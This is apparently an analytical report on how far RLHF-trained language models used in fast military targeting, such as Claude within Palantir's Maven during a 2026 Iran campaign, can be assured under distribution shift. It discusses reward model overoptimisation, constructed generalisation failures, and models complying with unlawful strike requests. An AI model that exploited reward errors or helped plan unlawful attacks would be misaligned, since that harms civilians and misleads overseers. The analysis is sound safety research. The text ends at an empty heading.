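# Language models trained with human feedback in fast military targeting: what can be assured outside test conditions

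## RLHF, distribution shift and formal guarantees

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains large language models, the programs behind chatbots, to give answers that score well on a learned measure of human preference. Armed forces have begun to use language models to help choose what to attack. In the 2026 war with Iran, Anthropic's model Claude suggested and ranked targets for US forces, according to press reports relayed in The Decoder's *US military uses Anthropic's Claude for AI-driven strike planning in Iran war*. Before such use, testers give the model a set of questions and count how often it answers correctly, admits that the evidence is too thin, and refuses requests it ought to refuse. The questions it faces in war differ from the test questions in ways that nobody wrote down beforehand, and no known method proves that it will behave there as it did in the tests.

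### How RLHF works

Training starts with pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a very large body of text. A model at this stage does little but continue text. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) compares how two models completed a sentence about who was president of the United States in 2006. The pretrained version of Llama 3.1 405B produced the right name and then a long run of loosely related internet text. Tülu 3 405B, which had gone through RLHF and other later training, gave the name and the dates of the two terms and stopped.

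Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, describe how OpenAI turned the pretrained model GPT-3 into InstructGPT. They took a method that earlier researchers had used to summarise texts and to continue them in a given style, and applied it to a broad range of written instructions. The team hired about 40 contractors, who first wrote examples of good answers. The team trained GPT-3 to imitate these examples, and the resulting model was the starting point for the later steps. The contractors then ranked between four and nine answers to the same prompt. A ranking of nine answers gives 36 pairwise comparisons.

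These comparisons train a second model, the reward model. It takes a prompt $x$ and an answer $y$ and returns a single number, $r(x,y)$. Training adjusts the reward model so that the gap between two scores predicts which answer a person would prefer:

$$P(y_w \text{ preferred to } y_l \mid x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l))}}$$

The chance of preference depends only on the gap in points. A lead of one point means a 73% chance, and a lead of two points means 88%. The numbers rest on noisy judgments. Contractors working for Ouyang and his team agreed with each other about 73% of the time, and reward models predicted the choices of contractors outside their training group with about 70% accuracy. Lambert calls the resulting reward signal a proxy at best.

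In the last step the language model writes answers to training prompts, the reward model scores them, and an optimisation algorithm shifts the language model towards answers with higher scores. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) states the standard objective as

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D},\,y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[\,r(x,y)-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\big]$$

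The symbols have these meanings:

- $\pi$ is the language model under training (the "policy"), which assigns a probability to every possible answer $y$ to a prompt $x$.
- $\mathcal{D}$ is the distribution of training prompts, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over prompts from $\mathcal{D}$ and the model's answers to them.
- $r(x,y)$ is the reward model's score.
- $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the starting model, which stays fixed.
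- $\mathrm{KL}$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of $\log(\pi(y\mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x))$ over the new model's answers. It is zero when the two models give every answer the same probability and grows as they part.
- $\beta$ is a positive number that sets the weight of the divergence.

The penalty is there because the reward model has errors. A language model that maximises the learned score alone may find and exploit them, as *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains, and end up with answers that score well and that no person would prefer. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes $\beta$ as the price of moving away from the starting model. The effect is easiest to see in the exact solution of the objective:

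$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

where $Z(x)$ only makes the probabilities add up to one. Suppose the starting model gives answer A with probability 90% and answer B with 10%, and the reward model scores B two points higher. With $\beta=1$, B rises to about 45%. With $\beta=0.5$ it rises to about 86%. So RLHF reweights what the starting model could already produce, and it does so on average over $\mathcal{D}$, which means that a prompt outside $\mathcal{D}$ contributes nothing to the quantity that training maximises.

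Developers now vary and extend this recipe. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) drops the separate reward model. Rearranging the exact solution gives the reward in terms of the two language models, as $\beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ plus a term that depends only on the prompt. That term cancels when one compares two answers to the same prompt, so the comparisons can train the language model directly. Constitutional AI replaces much of the human labelling with AI feedback. The model criticises and revises its own outputs against written principles, and the criticism becomes the training signal. According to *Transformer-Based Language Models Across Domain Verticals* (2026), this makes the final behaviour depend on the quality of the principles.

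Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards is a further addition, used where a program can check the answer, as in much of mathematics and coding. Lambert treats RLHF as one component of a longer post-training process that includes all these stages. Verifiable rewards remove one source of error, since nobody has to guess what people would prefer, but they require a correct answer to check against, which is seldom available when the question is whether a given building houses a command post.

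### Three kinds of distribution shift

The evaluation distribution is the range and frequency of inputs on which testers tried a model. Distribution shift is any difference between testing and use in the inputs or their correct answers. Developers often assume there is none. Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, call this the closed-world assumption, meaning that training, test and run-time data all come from the same distribution.

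$p$ denotes probabilities in testing and $q$ probabilities in use, $x$ is the input, and $y$ is its correct answer. The basic kinds of shift differ in which probabilities change between testing and use.

Covariate shift means that the inputs change, $q(x)\neq p(x)$, while the relationship between inputs and labels stays the same, $q(y\mid x)=p(y\mid x)$. Hodge and her co-authors give the example of a vision model that learned from daytime images and now works at night. A pedestrian in the dark is still a pedestrian, but the images look different. They list everyday causes: a blurred camera, more fog than the designers anticipated, or gaps in the data because some situations were too dangerous or expensive to record.

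Changed frequencies, which the literature calls label shift or prior probability shift, means that $q(y)\neq p(y)$ while $q(x\mid y)=p(x\mid y)$. The example in *Adjusted Count Quantification Learning on Graphs* (2025) is a disease whose signs are the same everywhere but whose prevalence is not. This sounds harmless, and it can ruin a system. Take a test that detects 95% of infected people and wrongly flags 5% of healthy ones. If half the population has the disease, 95% of the alarms are correct. If one person in twenty has it, only half of them are, although the test performs exactly as before on every sick and every healthy person. (Usage varies here: Hodge and her co-authors illustrate label shift with the arrival of a class that the training data lacked altogether.)

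Under concept shift, the correct answers change while the distribution of inputs stays the same, so $q(y\mid x)\neq p(y\mid x)$ but $q(x)=p(x)$. For example, the same newspaper article can count as local news in one city and world news in another. This kind of shift is the hardest to notice in operation, because checking only the inputs reveals nothing unusual. RLHF has a version of this problem. Developers collect preference data once, under controlled conditions, but Sahu and Wells (2026) point out in *Online Distributionally Robust LLM Alignment via Regression to Relative Reward* that people elsewhere may prefer different answers.

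Real changes tend to mix the kinds of shift. A hospital robot that moves from working with staff to working with patients faces both different inputs and different correct responses. *A generalized approach to label shift* (2025) notes that handling a shift is impossible without some assumption that links the old and new distributions. Any guarantee about new conditions therefore includes a claim about what has stayed the same, and someone has to defend that claim with knowledge of the field.

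### What has to be preserved

Preserved behaviour is behaviour measured in tests that stays the same in the field. For a model that supports targeting it covers at least four properties:

- accuracy: the share of answers that are correct, for instance on whether the vehicle in a report is a rocket launcher or a fuel truck;
- admitting uncertainty: the model flags a weak answer, or gives none, when the evidence does not settle the question;
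- following instructions: the output stays inside limits that the operator has set, such as a geographical area or a list of protected sites;
- refusing unlawful requests: the model does not help to plan an attack that the law forbids.

Each property needs its own evidence, because training can improve one and leave another unchanged or make it worse. InstructGPT, though an old model, is a clear example. On tasks where the answer should contain only information from the prompt, Ouyang and colleagues found invented content in 21% of its answers, compared with 41% for GPT-3. They found no significant improvement on two standard datasets for social bias. RLHF lowered scores on several public tests of reading comprehension and translation, and the team had to mix pretraining text back into training to recover most of the loss. The properties can also conflict. The team told its contractors to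 prioritize helpfulness to the user when collecting training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness in the final evaluation. A targeting model that learned mainly to be helpful could follow instructions very well but rarely refuse them, and an average score over both properties would hide how rarely it refuses.

"Stays the same" is also ambiguous, because it could refer to the model's outputs or to its accuracy. When the correct answer changes, for example because a school building has become a barracks or a barracks has become a school, a model that gives the same output as in the tests is wrong.

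### Three grades of assurance

People who call a system "assured" may have any of three quite different things in hand.

The strongest is a formal guarantee, a mathematical proof that the system meets a stated property for every input in a stated set. If $f$ is the system, $S$ the set and $\varphi$ the property, the proof establishes

$$\text{for all } x\in S:\ \varphi(x,f(x))$$

A proof that $\varphi$ holds for every input in $S$ does not depend on how often each input occurs, so an enemy who searches $S$ for the worst possible input cannot find one that violates $\varphi$. Such a proof requires mathematical definitions of both $S$ and $\varphi$. The set of all images within a given distance of a particular image can be defined this way, but so far the set of all unlawful requests cannot. The proof does not cover inputs outside $S$.

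A statistical bound is weaker. It limits an error rate with a stated confidence, for example "with 95% confidence, the model errs on at most 2% of cases", and it holds if the test cases represent the cases met in use. This condition is usually stated as exchangeability, which means that shuffling test cases and field cases together would not change their joint probability. Distribution shift violates this condition, so the bound is no longer guaranteed to hold.

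*General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2026) seeks to bound a model's error in new conditions using its error in the old ones and a measure of the distance between the two. This is useful where one can measure that distance, which takes data from the new conditions and, for concept shift, the correct answers for that data. Both are scarce early in a war. Sahu and Wells instead train against every distribution within a chosen distance of the training data. Their proofs limit the error in the model's estimated parameters, assuming that the reward has a simple linear form and the data has adequate coverage. They do not limit wrong answers in the field, which would be a different and harder result.

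Observed test performance is the weakest grade of assurance. It records how many test cases a particular version of the model got right on a particular date, so it needs no assumptions. Using it to predict performance on new cases requires an assumption about how they relate to the test cases. A supplier who measures 98% on a test set and advertises the model as "98% accurate" has made that assumption without stating it.

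Engineers try to avoid overstating such claims by tying them to an operational design domain, the written conditions in which a system is meant to work and for which it has been tested. Safety guarantees no longer hold outside the domain, and a system can also fail inside it. Hodge and colleagues show this with a traffic sign detector in a car built for Europe. Chinese signs lie outside the domain, so the written conditions rule them out. The conditions do not rule out rare European signs, which the detector may never have learned because so few training images contained them. Nor do they rule out signs that appear in the data but that the detector may fail to recognise because of how the training went.

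### The targeting cycle

Fast targeting follows a fixed sequence, which the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Publication 3-60, Targeting* sets out for targets that emerge too late for the day's plan. The first three steps are find (detect a possible target), fix (confirm its identity and location) and track (keep it under continuous observation). The target step is to choose the desired effect and the means, check the law of war, the no-strike list and the likely collateral damage, and obtain approval. The last two steps are engage (confirm that the target is hostile and attack it) and assess (compare the result with the intention). The Air Force released a revised edition on 1 May 2026, which according to its *Doctrine Quarterly* (2026) adds requirements on mitigating civilian harm. The earlier edition notes that staff may have only minutes to complete the targeting, which raises the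 risk because it leaves too little time for detailed coordination.

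## Describing the use: language models in targeting and the conditions they meet

An operational design domain for a targeting model has to state which steps of this cycle the model is used in, how fast it works at those steps, and what conditions it will meet. Much of what the public knows about these points comes from one campaign, the US air war against Iran that began on 28 February 2026 as Operation Epic Fury. A few officials have spoken about it on the record, but most of the detail comes from reporters' unnamed sources.

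### Claude inside the Maven Smart System

Palantir, a US software company, makes the Maven Smart System, a platform on which military staff view intelligence, draw up targets and coordinate operations. It combines more than 150 data inputs, according to *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), a Bloomberg investigation published in the Los Angeles Times. Bloomberg reporter Katrina Manson, who wrote the book *Project Maven*, counts more than 179 feeds in GZERO Media's *How the US military uses AI to "find, fix, and finish" targets* (2026). By May 2025, more than 20,000 military personnel were using the platform. Georgetown University researchers cited by The Decoder found that a team of 20 in one Army artillery unit could do the work of 2,000 staff.

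Maven handled targets before anyone connected a language model to it, so not everything it does should be attributed to Claude. According to The Decoder, the Washington Post reported that the system suggested hundreds of targets, gave their coordinates and ranked them by importance. The Guardian added that Palantir's system recommends weapons, taking account of stocks and past performance against similar targets, and uses automated reasoning to assess the legal grounds for a strike. It is unclear from these accounts whether Claude or another part of Maven does the legal assessment. "Automated reasoning" could mean a language model or a fixed set of rules, and the difference matters greatly for assurance because an inspector can read a fixed set of rules line by line.

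Analysts use Maven to look through satellite images and drone footage, according to sources who spoke to the BBC. The data then went to Claude and other large language models, which helped to identify possible military targets, according to TVN24's *Problemy Pentagonu z AI. "Nie można po prostu podłączyć i uruchomić"*, a Polish summary of the BBC's reporting. The technology also helped staff write one-page reports for their superiors. In MyJoyOnline's *Pentagon stops using Anthropic AI tools after blacklisting company, BBC told*, the same sources call Claude a critical tool for sorting through vast quantities of information.

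This work falls mostly in the find and fix steps of the targeting cycle, which Manson also names as the ones that AI has sped up. Choosing a weapon and checking the law belong to the target step. None of these reporters describes the model launching anything, and the US military maintains that commanders always make the final decision. On that description, Maven is a decision-support system, which recommends targets or actions to a person who decides, and not an autonomous weapon system, which once activated selects and engages targets without further human action. How much this distinction matters depends on what the person does with a recommendation. Manson describes an Army artillery targeter who began as a sceptic and ended up clicking "accept, accept, accept", with little insight into why the machine had flagged each target. Witnesses told Congress in September that human approval may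 not be enough to keep control, as Oliverio (2026) reported in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*.

Little of the information an assessor would most want is public. An official has confirmed on the record that the Pentagon was working to move Maven off Anthropic's models, but the claim that Claude suggested and ranked targets rests on press reports with unnamed sources. It is not publicly known which version of Claude was used, what instructions it ran under, or whether it saw the images themselves or only text that other software had produced from them. Nor is it known what share of its suggestions analysts rejected or what share turned out to be wrong. Without those two numbers, nobody outside the programme can compare the model's accuracy in the field with any test result, as they would need to do to establish preserved behaviour.

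### Targets processed, nominated and struck

Figures for the campaign's pace count different things. Some count targets processed, meaning candidates that a system has run through its software. Others count targets nominated, which a person or program has put forward for attack, or targets struck, which forces have attacked. Press reports often call all of these "targets".

Kane and Chaudhry (2026), in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, write that Central Command, the US headquarters for the Middle East, used Claude through Maven to "generate and prioritize" roughly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. They also give the Pentagon's total for the campaign. Set beside the other accounts, the numbers look like this:

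| What the figure counts | Figure | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Processing capacity | From about 1,000 to 5,000 targets a day with language models | Manson, in GZERO Media |
| Nominations by the system | "Hundreds", or roughly 1,000 in the first 24 hours | Washington Post reporting, relayed by The Decoder and by Kane and Chaudhry |
| Targets struck | About 1,000, or more than 1,000, in the first 24 hours | Press reports in The Decoder and the Los Angeles Times |
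| Strikes | 13,000 in 38 days | Pentagon data, in Kane and Chaudhry |

The two figures for nominations trace back to the same newspaper but do not agree. The higher one equals the number of targets struck on the first day, so a writer may have confused the two counts. The published figures are consistent with two possibilities. Maven may have nominated a few hundred targets, in which case most of the thousand that forces struck came from elsewhere, or it may have nominated a thousand and forces struck nearly all of them, in which case human review removed very few.

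The 13,000 strikes average about 340 a day, but they can't be converted into a number of targets because several strikes can hit the same one. Kane and Chaudhry put the first day's tempo at more than double that of the opening of the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The 5,000 figure is how many candidate targets the system can process in a day, and none of these sources claims that US forces struck that many. Processing 5,000 candidates in 24 hours means an average of one every 17 seconds, though many people can work in parallel.

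Planning also sped up. In earlier conflicts, staff took hours to list proposed targets and relate each one to the aims of the operation. People involved in the Pentagon's internal review told Bloomberg that before the attack on Iran, Maven condensed much of this work into several minutes. This kind of speed increases the number of errors even though the error rate stays the same. A system that gets one in every hundred nominations wrong produces 10 wrong nominations a day if it makes 1,000 and 50 if it makes 5,000, and the people who might notice a pattern in the errors have no more time to do so than before.

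### The school strike in Minab

On the first morning of the war, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, a town in southern Iran. Officials involved in the Pentagon's investigation told Bloomberg that the weapons were two US Tomahawk cruise missiles and that the strike resulted from many smaller failures rather than one catastrophic decision.

Reported death tolls differ. Iranian state media first reported 165 dead, when international reporters had almost no access to the area. By late March, UN and Iranian officials were citing at least 168 dead, more than 100 of them under 12, as Livingstone (2026) reported in *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push*. ARY News' *Pentagon initial report holds US military responsible for Iran school attack* (2026) lists 168 students and 14 teachers, which would make 182. The Minab prosecutor later gave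 a lower total of 156, including 120 students and 26 teachers, according to *Do not forget Minab* in the Iranian newspaper Tehran Times. Bloomberg reported more than 150 dead, at least 123 of them children. The US government had not confirmed a toll in March, when Fox News' *Hegseth announces Pentagon probe into deadly strike on Iranian school* also quoted a journalist who doubted the Iranian numbers. The later counts agree that more than 150 people died, most of them children.

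The accounts agree more closely on the cause. According to ARY News, people briefed on the preliminary inquiry told the New York Times in March that Central Command had based the target coordinates on outdated data from the Defense Intelligence Agency. The school stood less than 100 yards from a naval installation of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps and had once been inside its perimeter. Amnesty International's analysis of satellite images, which Livingstone cites, found that the wall separating the two was built between 2013 and 2016. Bloomberg's analysis found that the walls and separate entrances were complete by 2017, and an image from 2018 shows painted walls, a football pitch and play markings.

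According to Bloomberg, at least one analyst had noticed the changes and recorded them in 2019, but in a system that had no connection to the main military intelligence database, which informs targeting. That database continued to list the site as a Revolutionary Guard facility. Before the war, the administration's demand for an overwhelming first assault shortened the time for finalising targets, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's cuts had reduced Central Command's civilian-harm team from ten people to one. Nobody from a civilian-harm team reviewed the site, though Bloomberg reports that it is unclear whether a review would have prompted a warning.

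The evidence that AI played a role is weaker than the evidence that stale data did. Unnamed officials said that some Central Command personnel relied too much on the AI in Maven and expected it to flag old or inconsistent intelligence. It is not clear why they expected this. Palantir replied that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for finding deficiencies in it, and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. Palantir has an obvious interest in that answer, but the officials' account does not contradict it, because they did not say that the software checked the intelligence and got it wrong.

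The officials also said that the site was entered into Maven with its old classification, along with other candidates, and came out as one of the recommended targets for the first day. This leaves open whether Maven's software ranked the site or staff did so while using Maven. The unreleased investigation reportedly found over-reliance on AI, but published accounts of it do not establish that a model made an error. They do not show that Claude, or any other language model, proposed the school, misread an image of it or produced its coordinates.

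Publishing the report might settle the matter. Hegseth announced in March that Central Command had appointed a general from outside the command to investigate. By September, officials said, the work had been nearly complete for months. In October they expected the Pentagon to hold the report until after the November elections at the earliest, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*, while the Pentagon said the investigation was still going on. The United States had not publicly accepted responsibility by late September, although ARY News wrote in March that it had. According to Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*, a UN fact-finding mission has found reasonable grounds to believe that this strike, and one on the town of Lamerd that killed 22 people, were war crimes. The mission faulted the United States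 for not doing everything feasible to verify that the school was a military target.

Whatever part software played in this case, testers could easily miss an error of this kind. Suppose a database wrongly lists a building as a "Revolutionary Guard facility", and a model given that record ranks the site as a military target. The output is consistent with the record but wrong about the building. A tester who used the same database as the answer key would mark the output correct, because the test would measure only agreement with the database. The error would show up only after someone checked the record against what is actually at the site.

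### Changes that war brings

Minab was a case of concept shift, because the correct answer changed when the building's use changed. Other conditions also change during a war, some within hours, and a description of the intended use has to specify which of these changes the system is supposed to withstand.

According to The Decoder, the Iran war was the first in which the US military used advanced generative AI on a large scale in combat. Testers therefore had no earlier campaign of that kind to draw test cases from. They could use exercises, records of older wars or invented scenarios, but each of these has its own place names, vehicles, building styles and mix of military and civilian sites. A model that does well on them has not been tested on the new theatre's inputs or their frequencies, so its use there combines covariate shift with a change in base rates.

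**Damaged, jammed or blind sensors.** On the second day of the war, an Iranian drone killed six US soldiers at Port Shuaiba in Kuwait. The radar had not detected it, and a loudspeaker had announced the all-clear about 20 minutes earlier, according to an Army report described in The Straits Times' *Army made 'every effort' to prevent deaths from Iranian drone in Kuwait* (2026). The accounts mention no jamming, and the failure had nothing to do with Maven, but it shows that an empty screen can mean either that nothing is there or that the sensor missed it. If a system with more than 150 inputs loses one, a language model can still produce an equally fluent summary from the rest. Tests in which every feed works cannot show whether the model would detect a missing one.

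An enemy can adapt to a targeting model. During the war, Central Command warned Iranian civilians that the regime was launching from heavily populated areas, according to Fox News. If a model has learned to associate launchers with open ground and military fences, that association fails when launches come from between apartment blocks, and a model that learns the new pattern will start to treat apartment blocks as signs of a launcher. Decoys also exploit what a model has learned. If an enemy builds one convincing dummy for every real launcher, at best half of the launcher alerts are right, however well the model did in tests without dummies. Fog and darkness also change the model's inputs, but an enemy who watches what gets hit can search for inputs on which the model fails. An average error rate from a test is therefore a poor guide to the failures the enemy will find.

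**Buildings that change use.** A military site at Minab had become a school, and there were about ten years in which to update the records. In war, civilian sites also become military ones, and this happens faster. During the build-up, the US Army moved an operations centre from Camp Arifjan, a base, to Port Shuaiba, a working commercial seaport. An Iranian list from the previous year would have shown the port as civilian. The Army's planners had judged that the port's commercial use would deter an attack.

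**Rules of engagement** state when forces may attack and with what precautions. A change in these rules changes the correct answer even though every image and report stays the same. The Air Force published revised doctrine with added requirements on civilian harm in May 2026, after the Iran campaign had begun, so a target nomination that was adequate in April might fall short in June. A model's output can reflect a new rule only if someone puts the rule into its instructions or data. Practice can also change without a new rule. Review by a civilian-harm team was not mandatory but had become routine in recent years, and before the campaign the military decided not to involve the team in planning. A model tested on the assumption that the team would review its output would then be working without that review.

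If Maven recommends weapons partly on past performance against similar targets, as the Guardian reported, then the results of strikes it helped to plan influence its later recommendations. Those results cover only what forces attacked, not real targets that the system missed, so they can make the system look better than it is. Similarly, if a one-page report that a language model helped to write entered an intelligence database, the model might later retrieve it and treat its own earlier guess as a second source. Whether Maven keeps machine-written text apart from original reporting is not public.

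### Why the share of real targets matters

Changed frequencies weaken the alerts of a targeting system just as they weakened the alarms of the disease test in the earlier example. Take a system that detects 90% of true targets and correctly clears 95% of non-targets. These are invented figures, since no measured ones for Maven are public. Run 10,000 candidates through it, once with half of them real targets and once with 2%:

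| | Half are targets | 2% are targets |
|---|---|---|
| True targets | 5,000 | 200 |
| Non-targets | 5,000 | 9,800 |
| Correct alerts | 4,500 | 180 |
| False alerts | 250 | 490 |
| Missed targets | 500 | 20 |
| Share of alerts that are correct | about 95% | about 27% |

Written as odds, the relation between the share of real targets and the reliability of an alert is

$$\frac{P(\text{target}\mid\text{alert})}{P(\text{non-target}\mid\text{alert})}=\frac{0.90}{0.05}\times\frac{P(\text{target})}{P(\text{non-target})}$$

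An alert multiplies the odds by 18. Even odds become 18 to 1, but odds of 1 to 49 become only 18 to 49, and in that case nearly three alerts in four are wrong.

Overall accuracy, the usual summary figure, is the share of all candidates that the system classifies correctly. It rises from 92.5% when half the candidates are targets to 94.9% when 2% are, even though most of the system's alerts are then wrong. A program that never raised an alert would score 98% in the second case. To keep 95% of its alerts correct at a base rate of 2%, the system would have to clear about 99.9% of non-targets instead of 95%, which means cutting its false alarms by a factor of about 50.

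A campaign can move from one column of the table towards the other. Planners start with fixed sites that intelligence services have watched for years, where a large share of candidates may well be military. Once forces have struck those sites, they search for mobile launchers and improvised command posts among ordinary vehicles and buildings, where the share is likely to be far smaller. A test set with equal numbers of targets and non-targets is convenient because it gives testers enough of both, but it resembles the easier, early stage of the campaign.

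A second check helps if it fails for different reasons. If a second system has the same two rates and its errors are independent of the first system's, a flag from it multiplies the odds by 18 again, to 324 to 49, so about 87% of the candidates that both systems flag are real targets. If both systems read the same outdated database, they make the same errors at the sites where the database is wrong, and the second system adds nothing there.

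### When the model itself changes

The changes described so far were in the conditions around the model, but in 2026 the Pentagon changed the model itself. On 27 February, the day before the war began, Hegseth gave the department six months to stop using Anthropic's products, after a dispute over limits on their use. Kane and Chaudhry report that on 1 May the department raised the number of AI vendors with access to its most highly classified networks from one to eight.

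Accounts conflict on when the department stopped using Anthropic's models. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reports that Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, told reporters in September that about 90% of the classified work had moved off Anthropic's models and that all the Maven work had moved "months ago". After a court upheld the company's exclusion on 25 September, the department confirmed in MeriTalk's *DOD Halts Use of Anthropic AI* that it had stopped using Anthropic's products. It told the BBC the same, but the BBC's sources said that Claude was still in use the week before that statement, including in operations against Iran, and that it was embedded in Maven. Michael's account and the sources' could both be true, but only if the sources meant use outside Maven. The disagreement is a problem for assessors,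 because a test result is of little use if they cannot establish which model was running on a given day.

Michael gave reasons for the change that were unrelated to the dispute. He said relying on a single model had been a mistake because that model might fall behind its competitors. He also reported that Maven users liked newer versions of OpenAI's ChatGPT much better than Anthropic's model, and found xAI's Grok far faster than both. These reports of preference and speed don't show whether the new models identify buildings correctly more often, or more often indicate when they can't identify one.

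Strictly speaking, a new model is not distribution shift, since the inputs and their correct answers can stay as they were. It does break the link to earlier evidence. Let $R_p(f)$ be the error rate of model $f$ on the test distribution $p$, and $R_q(f)$ its error rate in the field. If $f'$ replaces $f$, then the gap between the old test result and the new field performance is

$$R_q(f')-R_p(f)=\big[R_q(f')-R_p(f')\big]+\big[R_p(f')-R_p(f)\big]$$

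A regression test, which repeats the earlier tests after a change, measures the second bracket. The first bracket is the gap between the new model's performance in tests and in the field, and field experience with the old model does not establish the size of that gap. Months of operational use of Claude would therefore be weak evidence about ChatGPT or Grok in the same role, even if the Pentagon had recorded every error.

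The surrounding software adds to the difficulty. Lauren Kahn, a former defence official now at Georgetown University, told the BBC that the slow removal of Claude showed that such systems "are not just plug and play". Engineers write instructions, data formats and checks to suit how one model behaves, and its replacement may respond to them differently. With eight vendors, there can be up to eight sets of such differences, and each vendor also releases new versions. The Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026 requires the department to adopt frontier models within 30 days of release. Kane and Chaudhry, who support faster adoption, argue that the department has not expanded its evaluation facilities, workforce or legal capacity to match.

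Some of the new models also differ from the commercial versions. Vincent describes frontier models tuned for government and military users on GenAI.mil, the department's platform for unclassified work. Her account does not establish whether the models now in Maven have been tuned similarly. If they have, results for the commercial versions may not apply to them, because further training can unintentionally change other behaviour, including how readily a model refuses requests.

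## Judging what RLHF training carries over to new conditions

Language models trained with RLHF usually handle requests that nobody specified in advance, which is much of their appeal to armed forces. But the evidence for this comes from past models and past requests, and the training procedure does not guarantee that a model running in Maven, whichever vendor supplies it, will handle a new kind of request.

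### What the objective leaves open

The RLHF objective is an average over training prompts, so it does not measure behavior on prompts that are absent from training. If two models behave identically except that one invents targets whenever a radar feed drops out, both get the same average unless some training prompt has a missing feed.

Rare prompts have very little effect on the training objective. Suppose one training prompt in 100,000 asks for help with an unlawful attack, and the model loses 10 points of reward whenever it complies. Complying every time lowers the average reward by only 0.0001 points. A change that made the model comply but gained an average of 0.001 points on the other prompts would still raise the objective. Developers can add many more prompts about unlawful attacks, but only of the kinds they have thought of.

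In practice, a model's behaviour on untrained prompts isn't arbitrary, because a neural network uses the same parameters for every prompt. Training on some prompts therefore changes its behaviour on others, usually in a helpful direction. The training objective does not determine that direction, and in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026) built a model whose behaviour on untrained prompts changes in the wrong direction.

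Researchers fine-tuned Gemma 3 1B, a small open model, on 1,500 transcripts to answer multiple-choice questions as one of two characters. "Alice" answers correctly when the question is labeled "Distribution: A" and refuses when it is labeled "Distribution: B". "Bob" does the reverse. The fine-tuned model played each character about half the time and scored 40% on both kinds of question. The researchers then used reinforcement learning to reward correct answers on 480 prompts, all labeled A. Accuracy rose to 63% on A and fell to zero on B, although the questions were identical apart from the label. Training had selected Alice because she earned more reward on A, so the model also refused questions labeled B.

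The same pattern appeared in three other models, the largest with 27 billion parameters. Another version used years as labels. Training on 2025 questions improved the model's answers to those questions, but it still underperformed on 2026 and 2027 questions. Further training on 2026 questions did not improve its answers to 2027 questions. A developer who retrains a targeting model on each month's data could in principle stay one month behind. Barzdukas and his co-authors planted these failures, so the experiments prove that such failures are possible but don't measure how common they are.

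### How errors in the reward model grow

Even on training prompts, the language model learns to give answers that the reward model scores highly, and the reward model is fitted to a limited set of comparisons. As training changes the language model's answers, they become less like the ones the reward model learned from. Measuring this effect in detail with human judgments is too expensive, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, replaced the human judges with a reward model of 6 billion parameters. This model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers. The team used the labels to train smaller "proxy" reward models, then optimised language models against the proxies.

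The proxy score kept rising. The score from the stand-in judge, which represents what people actually want, rose at first and then fell. With $d$ for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, and $a$ and $b$ for fitted constants, the true score under reinforcement learning followed

$$R(d)=d\,(a-b\log d)$$

which peaks at $d=e^{a/b-1}$. Past that point, more training makes the answers worse while the only score that a developer normally sees continues to improve. Larger proxies and more data raised the peak. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than chance.

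These were GPT-3-generation models, and the "true" score came from another model. However, the pattern has held in other set-ups. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the same formula fits methods such as DPO, which have no separate reward model to exploit.

More preference data helps, but slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive a ceiling on how much true reward a model can gain over its starting model:

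$$\Delta\le\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

Here $K$ is the KL divergence the developer allows, $M$ is the number of comparisons, $\sigma$ is the spread of true rewards among possible answers, and $p$ is the share of those answers that are relevant to a given prompt. With $p=1$, going from 10,000 comparisons to a million raises the limit set by the data by only about 21%. The team checked the growth rate using a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the judge and up to 300,000 comparisons. Their law explained 97% to 99% of the variation in the results.

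The quantity $p$ matters most for new conditions. Aouad and his co-authors treat it as a stylised measure of how well preferences collected on some prompts carry over to others. When $pM$ is close to zero, so is the ceiling. A large collection of preferences about everyday requests may contain few answers that bear on whether a building houses a command post, in which case its size gives no assurance. The theory assumes that the rewards of different answers are independent, so that learning about one answer reveals nothing about a similar one. Real networks generalise between similar answers, so the formula cannot predict performance on a particular military prompt.

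The KL penalty is meant to limit these errors by keeping the model close to its starting point. In experiments by Gao and colleagues, it worked like stopping the training early. It did not improve the true score a model could reach at a given divergence, though they warn that this result may be sensitive to their settings. The penalty's protection is also limited by how well the starting model behaves. Suppose the reward model gives a lawful and an unlawful proposal the same score because its training data contained nothing like either. The exact solution to the objective then leaves the starting model's probabilities unchanged. If the starting model proposes the unlawful strike 5% of the time, so does the finished model, and nobody has shown that the starting model was safe in the new setting.

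A trained model can have a small average divergence from its starting model and still behave very differently on some prompts. If the starting model complies with a certain dangerous request 1% of the time and the trained model always complies, the divergence on that request is about 4.6. If such requests make up one prompt in 10,000, they add less than 0.0005 to the average, which no developer would notice.

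### Evidence that good behaviour carries over

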